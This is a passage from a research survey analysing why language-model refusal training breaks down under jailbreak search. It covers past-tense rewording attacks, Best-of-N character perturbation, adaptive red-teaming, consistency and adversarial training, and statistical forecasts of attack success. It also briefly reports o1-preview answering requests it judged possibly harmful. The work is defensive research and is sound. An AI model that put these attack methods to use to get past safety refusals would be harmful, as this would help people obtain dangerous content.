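Comparing two generations of models supports the coverage explanation. Attack suffixes that an earlier gradient search had found against another model succeeded on 47 percent of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1 percent against the newer GPT-4o. Rewriting requests in the past tense, scored by the same judge, succeeded on 47 percent against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65 percent against GPT-4o. OpenAI had apparently dealt with the known attack without making the model more robust to past-tense requests, which nobody had tried before.

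Andriushchenko and Flammarion then changed the training coverage by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests. They mixed these examples with varying amounts of ordinary conversation and tested the model on the other 50 requests.

| Share of refusals in training data | Attack success, 20 rewordings | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
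| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The 2 percent mixture is the most informative because it cut the success rate by two-thirds with only a small increase in over-refusal, and the benefit extended to requests that weren't in the training data. Larger shares made the model much more cautious in general, which could account for some of the improvement. The 2 percent result is good evidence that a gap existed and that training could fill it. But the test used the same tense as the training, so it doesn't show whether the model also became more robust to other kinds of rewording.

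Models may also judge questions about the past to be less dangerous. Rewording requests in the future tense worked less well than in the past tense. It succeeded 61 percent of the time on GPT-4o and only 5 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the past tense succeeded 53 percent of the time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may see historical questions as more benign, or that the training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events.

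OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, provides some evidence for the second possibility. The past-tense attack succeeded on 78 percent of requests. In successful attacks, the summary of the model's reasoning tended to include a statement that the request might be harmful, and the model often answered anyway because the question was about history. This looks more like misjudging a request the model understood than failing to recognize an unfamiliar form. Fine-tuning could have corrected that judgment too, so the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't settle which explanation is right.

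### Training that carries over to other forms

If models fail on every form of request that their training leaves out, training on one form shouldn't help much with others. Consistency training partly tests this. Developers take the model's answer to a clean request and train it to give the same answer when that request is wrapped in a jailbreak.

Irpan and colleagues built their training set from cases in which the model refused the clean request but answered the wrapped one. This gave them 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, fell from 67.8 to 2.9 percent. The test used fixed attacks, some with wrappers from the training data and some with new ones, so the combined figure doesn't show how much of the benefit extended to new wrappers.

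The model also refused more harmless requests that looked suspicious. A variant that matched the model's internal activations instead of its answers caused less over-refusal but stopped fewer attacks. Attacks succeeded 38.1 percent of the time with activation matching, compared with 5.7 percent with answer matching. The model answered 88.3 percent of the suspicious-looking harmless requests with activation matching, compared with 75.5 percent with answer matching. Each figure is an average over two test sets.

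*AttentionSwitch* provides stronger evidence that training can carry over, because the defense rejected more than 96 percent of fixed attacks whether or not its training included jailbreaks. The version trained without jailbreaks used only 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones.

A model can't learn much about which requests are harmful from fifteen requests. The five models in the experiment already rejected an average of 71 percent of the attacks before the defense was added. The defense leaves each model's weights unchanged and uses the model's own refusals as training targets, so it probably makes an existing tendency to refuse easier to trigger. If so, the models already had most of the ability they needed to refuse these attacks, even in forms where they had been failing.

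### The same defenses under adaptive search

*AttentionSwitch* also reports results for new runs of PAIR and GCG against the version trained on plain requests. The fixed prompts appear to come from earlier runs of the same two attacks against the undefended models. These are the average success rates over the five models:

| Attack | No defense | Defended, fixed prompts | Defended, fresh search |
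|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 51.1% | 6.2% | 18.5% |
| GCG | 30.5% | 4.4% | 11.1% |

Training on plain requests reduced the success rate of both attacks by almost two-thirds even under a fresh search, so at least part of the improvement was real. But the remaining success rate was about three times as high under a fresh search as with the old prompts. The difference was largest for Llama 3.1 8B. Without the defense, PAIR succeeded 28.5 percent of the time. With the defense, it succeeded 1.7 percent of the time using the old prompts and 21.7 percent using a fresh search.

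Consistency training has done better against an adaptive attacker, at least within one style of attack. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed how the model learns from each pair of prompts. In the older method, the model imitates a stored answer to the clean request. In theirs, the model writes its own answer $y$ to the wrapped request $\tilde{x}$, while a frozen copy of the original model sees only the clean request $x$. Training reduces the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for each token of the answer:

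$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x).$$

If the model starts to comply, the frozen copy assigns a very low probability to the model's words, because the copy would have refused the clean request. The difference is then large, and training makes the model less likely to write those words again.

For the adaptive test, Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each target. Each attacker trained on 15 harmful requests and then had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 others, with access to the target's replies between rounds. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

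| Target | Attack | No added training | Stored answers | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Fixed | 31.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | Adaptive | 95 | 16.9 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Fixed | 37.8 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Adaptive | 100 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Fixed | 36.2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Adaptive | 94 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's figures for the older method are inconsistent. The main text gives adaptive success rates of roughly 12 and 4 percent for the two Qwen models, but the table of detailed results gives higher rates. The new method does better than either set of figures.

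The older method's perfect result on gpt-oss-20b is misleading, because the training badly damaged the model. Its score on a set of math problems fell from 90.6 to 6.8 percent. The new method lowered that score only to 88.4 percent, but it lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 80.8 to 59.2 percent.

The near-zero success rate is still impressive, since the same attacker succeeded on almost every request against the original models. But all the training attacks were role-play and invented scenarios, and the attacker saw examples of the same style in every round. The experiment shows that training on one style of attack can protect a model from a search that mostly stays within that style. An attacker that switched to encoded text or the past tense might do much better, as the coverage explanation predicts.

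### Training on principles instead of cases

Developers might also not have to cover every form if they teach a model why it should behave in a certain way. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared this approach with training on cases. They first trained a model to act well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test. The model misbehaved less on the test but not in separate automated audits. They warn that such training is risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much less common.

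Other training material looked nothing like the test but improved the model's behavior more widely. It included documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to act and why, and fiction about AIs behaving admirably. Similarity to the test was therefore a poor guide to which training would generalize.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also found training methods with wide effects. They had AI agents develop ways to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimized for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

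Neither result is much evidence of how well a model refuses under attack. The dilemmas in *Teaching Claude Why* concern a model's own conduct when it acts as an agent, so a model could improve on them and still answer a disguised request for help with fraud. An audit score is an average, so it doesn't show how well the model would resist a search for inputs that make it fail.

### What would refute the explanation

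The coverage explanation makes testable predictions only if there is a way to tell which prompts the training distribution covers without checking whether the model refused them. Otherwise, a defender of the explanation can account for any successful attack by saying the prompt was outside the distribution, and for any refusal by saying it was inside.

Languages and tenses show how this can happen. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite research in which refusal training in English carried over to other languages, though Wei and colleagues list translation among the disguises that can get past safety training. A translated request may share almost no words with the original, while a change of tense alters only a few, so the translation is much further from the training data in wording. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models represent the same sentence similarly in different languages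 but represent different tenses differently. They may be right, but they didn't measure those representations. If the only evidence that two tenses are far apart is that refusal doesn't carry over between them, the argument is circular.

A fair test has to define what the training covered before anyone attacks the model. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) does part of this by classifying failures according to the domains of language that a model's training covered. Researchers who control the training data could go further and deliberately leave some forms of input out of refusal training. For example, they might choose twelve forms, use harmless requests to check that the base model understands all of them, and include six at random in its refusal training. A search could then use any of the twelve.

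The explanation predicts that attempts in the six omitted forms will succeed more often than attempts in trained forms. Suppose half of the search's attempts use omitted forms. If 90 percent of the successful attempts use them, an attempt in an omitted form is nine times as likely to succeed as one in a trained form. If only half of the successful attempts use them, coverage made no difference and the explanation is wrong for that model. The comparison has to be per attempt because an adaptive search makes more attempts in whichever forms seem to be working.

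Nobody seems to have run this experiment. The past-tense experiment comes closest, because adding a missing form to the training data made attacks in that form fail. *AttentionSwitch* counts against a strict version of the explanation, since a model can improve on forms that its additional training never included. That evidence is limited because the original models' developers may have already trained them on some of those forms.

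The difference between the two kinds of consistency training is harder to explain this way. Han and colleagues used the same pairs of prompts for both methods, so the training inputs covered the same forms. Yet the adaptive attacker succeeded on 16.9 percent of requests against one version of Qwen3 4B and none against the other. Something other than input coverage must have caused this. It could be the amount of training, since the more robust version was trained on the data 18 times and the other only five. The more robust version was also trained on many of its own answers instead of one stored answer for each prompt.

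Rainbow Teaming is another difficult case for this explanation. Samvelyan and colleagues trained a model on attacks from every combination of topic and style in their grid, yet a fresh search of the same grid still found attacks that worked. If a "form" means one of those combinations, training had covered all of them and the prediction failed. The new attacks could have differed in some finer way that the labels don't capture, but if each new wording counts as a new form, the explanation amounts to saying that the search found prompts that weren't in the training data, which would be true of almost any successful search.

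## The third explanation: optimization pressure

A model with a robust refusal mechanism and no gaps in its training coverage would still look worse under search than on a fixed test set. The score on a fixed set estimates how often the model fails. A search tries many prompts and keeps the ones that work, so its result depends on the worst failure it finds. On this explanation, the same model scores differently because the tests measure different things, and the gap alone doesn't show that the training generalized badly.

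### The effect of repeated tries

Suppose each attempt at a harmful request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $n$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n\approx 1-e^{-pn}.$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p=0.001$, a fixed set of 500 attempts would contain no successes 61 percent of the time, and the developer would then report a perfect score. A search of 2,000 attempts against the same model has about an 86 percent chance of at least one success. In general, an attacker needs about $0.7/p$ attempts for an even chance of success and $3/p$ for a 95 percent chance.

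The formula fails if the attempts aren't separate. When a model always picks its most probable next token, sending it the same prompt 2,000 times counts as only one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that only randomness in the attack, or in the target and its defenses, makes the attempts differ. It recommends reporting the ratio of distinct responses to attempts, which was at least 0.97 in its main experiments. This is only a minimum check, because differently worded refusals can have the same cause.

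The formula also gives the wrong answer if $p$ is an average over requests of unequal difficulty. If $p$ is 0.002 for half the requests and zero for the rest, making 2,000 attempts at each request succeeds at least once for 49 percent of the requests, while the formula gives 86 percent.

### The measured curve for Best-of-N

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts on real models. The method makes random changes to the characters of a request, sends the result to the model, and repeats this until a judge flags a harmful response or it reaches the limit on attempts. It never uses a response to choose the next change, so it comes close to testing repetition alone. The researchers ran it on 159 requests from HarmBench and checked the apparent successes by hand.

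Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6 percent of the requests when asked once in plain form. The attack succeeded on 41 percent of them within 100 attempts and 78 percent within 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from zero to 50 percent. For most of the models, the success rate after $n$ attempts roughly followed a power law:

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}_n)\approx a\,n^{-b}.$$

A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates.

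A power law is surprising here, because the many-tries formula implies that the chance of holding out falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that each individual request does follow the formula. The average behaves differently because a few requests are extremely hard. If the density of requests with success probability $p$ is close to $Cp^{b-1}$ when $p$ is small, the share that remains unbroken after many attempts is

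$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n f(p)\,dp\;\approx\;C\int_0^\infty p^{\,b-1}e^{-np}\,dp\;=\;C\,\Gamma(b)\,n^{-b}.$$

When most requests have been broken, this share nearly equals $-\log(\mathrm{ASR}_n)$, which gives the measured curve. With $b=0.3$, for example, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts to halve the number of unbroken requests. The same reasoning explains why the success rate against Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law. The attack broke every request within the budget, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average down.

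How hard a request is seems to depend partly on the request itself. Hughes, Price and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts each took, and the rank correlations between most pairs of models were 0.6 to 0.8. The correlations between a model trained with Circuit Breakers and other models were only 0.3 to 0.5, which suggests that this training changed which requests were hard and didn't just lower $p$ by the same factor for every request.

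Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this idea to make forecasts. They fit a distribution to the success probabilities of the requests, take the exponent $b$ from it, and extrapolate from $n$ attempts to a larger number $N$:

$$1-\mathrm{ASR}_N\approx(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{b}.$$

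If an attack has broken 60 percent of the requests after 100 attempts and $b=0.4$, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84 percent. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 attempts per request were off by an average of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. The ranking of attacks can also reverse as the budget grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than a rival attack on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

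Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent is fixed. In a test with 400 requests and 10,000 attempts at each, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Biroli's model assumes fewer extremely hard requests than a power law does, and for two Qwen models it predicted the results at large budgets more accurately than the method of Feng and colleagues. If Biroli is right, extending a fixed power law will tend to understate the risk from a large budget, as the forecasts of Hughes, Price and colleagues did for the weakest models.

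The evidence comes mainly from attacks that add random noise to a small model's internal representation of the prompt, although the pattern also held for changes to the text. The main judge was poor. In a blind review of one model's responses, only 14 percent of those it had flagged were harmful. Biroli therefore repeated the analysis with stricter judging, and the forecasts still held.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

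These curves describe repeated attempts at a set of requests. A developer about to release a model has a related problem, because users will send far more prompts than any test can include. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how dangerous the worst of those prompts will be.

Each test prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that a response sampled from the model shows the unwanted behavior. A prompt that drew a refusal may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million or one in a hundred. These probabilities therefore provide information about how close the model came to failing, even when a test produces no failures.

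The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three families of distributions, whatever the original distribution was. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel family, describes the highest values of the transformed score

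$$\psi=-\log(-\log p).$$

It follows that the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ is close to a straight line in the upper tail. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the line is equivalent to a power law with constants $K$ and $c$:

$$-\log Q(n)=K\,n^{-c}.$$

For example, suppose a test of 1,000 prompts finds that one in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The logarithm of this threshold shrinks in magnitude by a third when $n$ grows tenfold. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, one prompt in 10,000 will exceed about 0.002, and one in 100,000 will exceed about 0.017. The worst prompt in the test would almost always draw a refusal, but the worst of 100,000 would succeed about one time in 60.

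Jones and colleagues tested this on 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but some misses were large, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for their extreme-value method.

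In most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling, but real harmful answers can take many forms. A smaller experiment sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted when the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. Sampling takes a lot of compute, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tries to reduce it by steering a model toward harmful responses and then correcting for the steering.

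The worst prompt isn't the only source of risk. If users send $n$ prompts with elicitation probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the chance of at least one harmful response is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which is the many-tries formula with a different $p$ for each attempt. This risk can be high even when every $p_i$ is tiny. The forecasts do require the later prompts to come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. They also see problems with searching for failures directly. An optimizer can find failures too rare ever to matter in practice, and can miss common ones by searching in the wrong place.

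### Failures too rare to sample

A failure with a probability of one in a billion won't appear in any random test of practical size. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate the probability that a small model, with one, two or four layers, chooses a particular rare token as its next word. They ran each model on about 4 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, picked tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

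One approach, importance sampling, looks for inputs that cause the event and then corrects for having looked. If $D$ is the original distribution of inputs and $q$ is a distribution that favors likely failures, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\text{failure}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure}]\right].$$

If $q$ produces a failure a million times as often as $D$ does, the estimate gives that failure a weight of one millionth. Wu and Hilton built one version of $q$ by adapting GCG, the gradient-based jailbreak search. Any red-teaming method can provide a similar estimate if the researcher can calculate the ratio $D(x)/q(x)$. In principle, one search could therefore show both that a failure exists and how common such failures are, which this explanation treats as separate measurements.

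The other approach, which doesn't need to find any failures, splits each of the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, recombines parts from different inputs to create billions of synthetic activations, and counts how many would produce the rare token. Both approaches beat random sampling, but importance sampling was more accurate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies a source of bias in the second approach, which treats the two parts as independent when they are only guaranteed to be uncorrelated.

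Wu and Hilton still think it worth pursuing, because it might work where search can't. Suppose a model fails only when a cryptographic hash of its input equals one particular value. No search could feasibly find such an input, but anyone who understood the mechanism could calculate how rare the failure was. A developer could also train a model to lower such an estimate. Lowering an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, since it means finding failures and training on them. So far the methods apply only to single tokens and to inputs whose tokens are drawn independently, a much simpler setting than harmful answers to realistic prompts.

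### Selection and adaptation

Optimization pressure can work in two ways. Selection means drawing more attempts from one distribution and keeping the successes. Adaptation means using the model's responses to change the distribution from which the next attempt comes. Best-of-N uses only selection. Let $p_t$ be the chance that attempt $t$ succeeds given that all earlier ones failed. The chance of success within $n$ attempts is then

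$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-p_t).$$

For a single request under selection, $p_t$, the chance that attempt $t$ succeeds, stays fixed at $p$. An effective adaptive search raises it. If $p_t$ starts at 0.001 and feedback multiplies it by 1.01 with each attempt, the search has an 86 percent chance of at least one success after about 305 attempts. If $p_t$ stayed at 0.001, reaching the same chance would take about 2,000 attempts.

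The difference grows after the developer improves the model. If retraining makes the initial $p$ ten times lower, an attacker who relies on selection needs about 20,000 attempts, ten times as many as before. The adaptive attacker needs about 530, less than twice as many, provided the retraining hasn't also made the feedback less useful. The results for Meta SecAlign look similar, since its fine-tuning helped far more against a fixed template than against an adaptive search.

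Under pure selection, the outcome depends only on $p$ and $n$. An archive, a grid of attack styles or a tree of rewrites can't help if every attempt comes from the same distribution. The choice of search algorithm matters only because algorithms differ in how they use feedback. Rainbow Teaming had a lower success rate when it generated every prompt from scratch, which is evidence that its feedback helped.

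The starting distribution matters too, even without feedback. When Hughes, Price and colleagues added a prepared prefix to their requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of attempts needed for a 74 percent success rate fell from about 6,000 to 274. A weaker model can also be the better choice for writing attacks if it writes enough of them. In one comparison by Jones and colleagues, the best use of a fixed budget was to have the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku write ten times as many attack prompts as Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have written within that budget. If an experiment compares two search algorithms but uses different models to write the attacks, the difference in results may therefore come from the models.

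*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of feedback. It compares picking at random from a fixed pool of known jailbreaks with using bandit algorithms, which learn from past results which jailbreaks tend to work. With only the ten weakest jailbreaks left in the pool, the bandit algorithms succeeded about 50 percent of the time on average across 15 models, and random choice about 20 percent. The feedback changed only how often the attacker used each existing jailbreak.

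Selection can still account for much of what looks like adaptation, which is suggested by how many of tree search's successes against Fable 5 came on the first step. A useful control would run an adaptive search with the same attacking model and number of queries, but replace the target's responses with responses to unrelated attempts. Any remaining success would have to come from selection and the starting distribution.

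### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a result that seems to make failure inevitable. If a model has any probability of behaving badly, then under certain assumptions some prompt will make it do so reliably. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved one $P_+$:

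$$P(s)=\alpha P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)P_+(s),\qquad \alpha>0.$$

Alignment training makes $\alpha$ small. But once the model has read a prompt $s$, Bayes' rule gives the ill-behaved component a new weight:

$$w(s)=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}}.$$

A prompt that is much more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$ pushes this weight toward one. The theorem assumes that, on average, each further sentence drawn from $P_-$ adds more than a fixed amount $\beta$ to the logarithm of $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$. It also assumes that $P_-$ scores no higher than some negative number $\gamma$ on a scale of behavior from −1 to 1, whatever the prompt. Then some prompt brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, for any $\epsilon>0$, and its length in sentences is at most about

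$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right).$$

If $\alpha$ is one in a billion, $\beta=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, five sentences are enough. Making the ill-behaved component another billion times rarer raises the number only to about nine, because the length depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$.

Real models easily meet the condition that bad behavior have nonzero probability, since a language model normally gives at least a tiny probability to every string. The other assumptions are much stronger. Any distribution can be written as a mixture, but the theorem requires the ill-behaved component to stay bad after every prompt and to stay distinguishable from the rest however long the text becomes. A model trained to refuse after long stretches of hostile text might contain no such component, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply, even though the model would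 still have some chance of giving a harmful answer to any given prompt.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. They couldn't extract a real ill-behaved component, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to express disagreeable attitudes and used its output to prompt the original. The original model began to behave the same way after a few sentences, close to the three that their fitted values predicted. An instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show that every refusal can be undone this way, because current models are trained much more heavily to refuse detailed help with a crime than to avoid expressing unpleasant attitudes.

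The theorem also sets no upper limit on the number of queries an attacker needs, so a five-sentence prompt might exist but take more queries to find than any attacker could make. The proof constructs the prompt by sampling from $P_-$. An outsider can't do that directly, although the experiment shows that an imitation of $P_-$ can be good enough.

### Whether every model fails under enough search

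If optimization pressure explained everything, every model would fail under enough search. In one sense this follows from the many-tries formula, because $1-(1-p)^n$ approaches one as $n$ grows for any $p$ above zero. But the prediction is almost impossible to test, since a defender of the explanation can always respond to a failed search by asking for a larger budget. It also has little practical importance, because if $p$ is one in a billion, the chance that at least one of 2,000 independent attempts succeeds is about 0.0002 percent.

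How fast the risk grows matters, and it differs enormously between models. Consistency training protected Qwen3 4B from the kind of adaptive attacker that had previously succeeded on nearly every request, and retraining more than halved the success rate of a fresh Rainbow Teaming search. The pressure was the same before and after, so the models must have changed. Optimization pressure explains why a small $p$ turns into a large success rate, but not why $p$ is one in a thousand for one model and one in a billion for another. Shallow refusal and gaps in the training distribution could explain that difference, so the three explanations are largely compatible.

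A more useful test is whether the success rate levels off as the budget grows. A plateau below 100 percent would count against the idea that pressure alone is enough, but it can have several other causes. In Hughes, Price and colleagues' experiments, the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened because the attack stopped at the first flagged success and didn't resume even when human reviewers later overturned it.

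Slow growth can look like a plateau too. Under a power law with $b=0.1$, the attacker needs about 1,000 times as many attempts to halve the number of unbroken requests, so the curve would look flat on an ordinary graph. A search can also level off because it has started to repeat itself.

If none of these applies, a plateau puts an upper bound on how often that particular attack works. When 10,000 independent attempts at a request all fail, $p$ is below about 0.0003 with 95 percent confidence. Biroli found that under stricter judging, up to 43 of 400 requests remained unbroken after 10,000 attempts. This doesn't show that they are unbreakable, and for one of the Qwen models the fitted curve predicts that about twice as many attempts would break even the hardest. The bound also applies only to the distribution the attempts came from. A plateau under Best-of-N shows little about an adaptive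 search, which could move to prompts that random character changes would never produce. If several adaptive searches with different starting points and different uses of feedback all levelled off on the same requests, that would be much better evidence that the model's refusals of those requests had generalized.

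## One round of training on attacks found by search

After a search has found attacks that work, developers can train the model to refuse them. This is a form of adversarial training, which ideally minimizes a model's worst failures instead of its average ones:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}(y)}\mathcal{L}(\theta;x)\Big].$$

Here $y$ is a harmful request, $\mathcal{X}(y)$ is the set of all prompts that make the request in some form, and $\mathcal{L}(\theta;x)$ is a loss that is high when a model with parameters $\theta$ complies with prompt $x$. The inner maximization finds the most effective attack on the current model, and the outer minimization trains the model against it.

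Nobody can calculate the maximum over all possible prompts, so developers use a search $A$ as an approximation. In a single round, they run the search once against the original model $\theta_0$ and train on whatever it finds:

$$\theta_1=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{x\in A(\theta_0)}\mathcal{L}(\theta;x).$$

The attacks stay fixed while the model trains on them, so a low loss on $A(\theta_0)$ shows only that the old attacks have stopped working. To find out whether new attacks work, a tester needs to run the search again on the trained model, which gives $A(\theta_1)$.

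The three explanations for the gap make different predictions about this fresh search. If refusal depends on a shallow feature, training should make the feature activate in more situations, but the search should still find ways to avoid it, unless training has also given the model other mechanisms for refusing. If training covered too few kinds of attack, the model should resist attacks that resemble its training attacks, and the search should succeed mainly with kinds that training left out. More varied training attacks should then help, even if their number stays the same.

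Because search optimizes for attacks that still work, training is likely to look much better on a fixed test than under search, and the attacks the search still finds may have nothing in common.

### The Rainbow Teaming experiment

Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B on 1,200 attacks from Rainbow Teaming and held out another 300. They generated the target refusals using Llama 2-chat 70B with a system prompt written for the purpose.

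| Test | Judge | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks | GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| Held-out attacks | Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| PAIR on JailbreakBench | Llama Guard | 14% | 0% |
| Fresh Rainbow Teaming search | GPT-4 | 92% | 39% |

The PAIR result is weak evidence that the training carried over to another kind of attack. PAIR rarely succeeded against the original model, and zero successes on 100 behaviors is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3 percent. The description of the experiment also leaves open whether the researchers ran PAIR again on the retrained model or reused its earlier prompts.

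### Whether selection could explain the remaining failures

The held-out test tried each attack once, whereas the fresh search tried many candidates for each cell of its grid, and this difference could matter. The search ran for 2,000 iterations with at least 16 candidates in each, or at least 32,000 in total. The similarity filter discarded about 24 percent of them, which leaves a rough estimate of at least 240 candidates for each of the 100 cells.

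Suppose that every candidate has the same independent chance of success, and that a cell ends up with a successful attack if any of its candidates succeeded. The many-tries formula then gives

$$0.92=1-(1-p_0)^{240},\qquad 0.39=1-(1-p_1)^{240},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the success rates per candidate before and after training. The solutions are about 1 percent and 0.2 percent.

If the new candidates had succeeded at the held-out attacks' rate of 0.3 percent, the search would have found successful attacks for about 51 percent of the cells. It found them for 39 percent, so selection alone could explain the remaining failures, even if the search found no particular weakness in the retrained model.

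This conclusion depends on how many candidates each iteration tried. If each had tried only one, there would have been 20 candidates per cell. At a success rate of 0.3 percent, only 6 percent of cells would then have had a successful attack, and the 39 percent would have been strong evidence that the search had adapted. The published settings for the safety experiments list a batch size of 32, which would make selection an even more plausible explanation.

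Under the same assumptions, training made each candidate about five times less likely to succeed, regardless of the number of candidates, because $\ln 0.08/\ln 0.61\approx 5.1$. The success rate on the held-out attacks fell much more, by a factor of about 300. But the earlier search had selected those attacks because they worked on the original model, and the training targeted the weaknesses they exploited, while a new candidate may exploit different ones.

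Several of the assumptions are doubtful. The 0.3 percent is one successful attack out of 300, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 1.8 percent. Over that range, the predicted result of a fresh search runs from 2 to 99 percent. The calculation therefore shows only that selection could have been enough.

The candidates also weren't independent, because the search generates new prompts by altering earlier ones. One success can make others more likely, and an average success rate per candidate would hide this adaptation. The full algorithm did better against the original model than a version that generated every prompt from scratch, so some adaptation probably occurred here too.

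Cells also received different numbers of candidates, because the search favors weak cells. Once most cells held strong attacks against the original model, the search could concentrate on the few that didn't. Against the retrained model, it had to spread its attempts over many more weak cells. The fivefold improvement may therefore be an overestimate.

Cells may also differ in difficulty. If 39 percent of them were easy to attack and the rest were impossible, a longer search would find nothing more, although the formula predicts further successes. Finally, the archive keeps whichever response its judge model rates as more harmful, and GPT-4 might rate them differently. The archive may therefore have discarded some attacks that GPT-4 would have counted as successful, so the true rates per candidate could be higher than calculated.

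A better test would attack the retrained model with the version of the search that writes every prompt from scratch, using the same number of candidates. That version can't build on its earlier successes, so the result would show how much selection can achieve without adaptation.

### Fresh attacks on other retrained models

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, measured how long people took to find a failure. They trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt. They then collected examples it wrongly accepted, retrained it on them, and repeated this with other kinds of attack, for three rounds in total.

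Contractors using an editing tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 to 44 minutes. If the contractors worked at a steady pace, each attempt became about half as likely to succeed. Even after three rounds, this improvement is smaller than the rough estimate for Rainbow Teaming, though the tasks and attackers were very different.

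The usual test on ordinary data would have shown no improvement, because the original and final classifiers both missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations in a large random sample. A fixed test can therefore understate the benefit of adversarial training as well as exaggerate it.

Ziegler and colleagues also checked whether training had replaced old failures with new ones. Attacks found against the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions. Most of the remaining failures had evidently existed all along, so training had removed some failures without creating many new ones. Researchers could run the same check on refusal training by searching for new attacks on the retrained model and trying them on the original.

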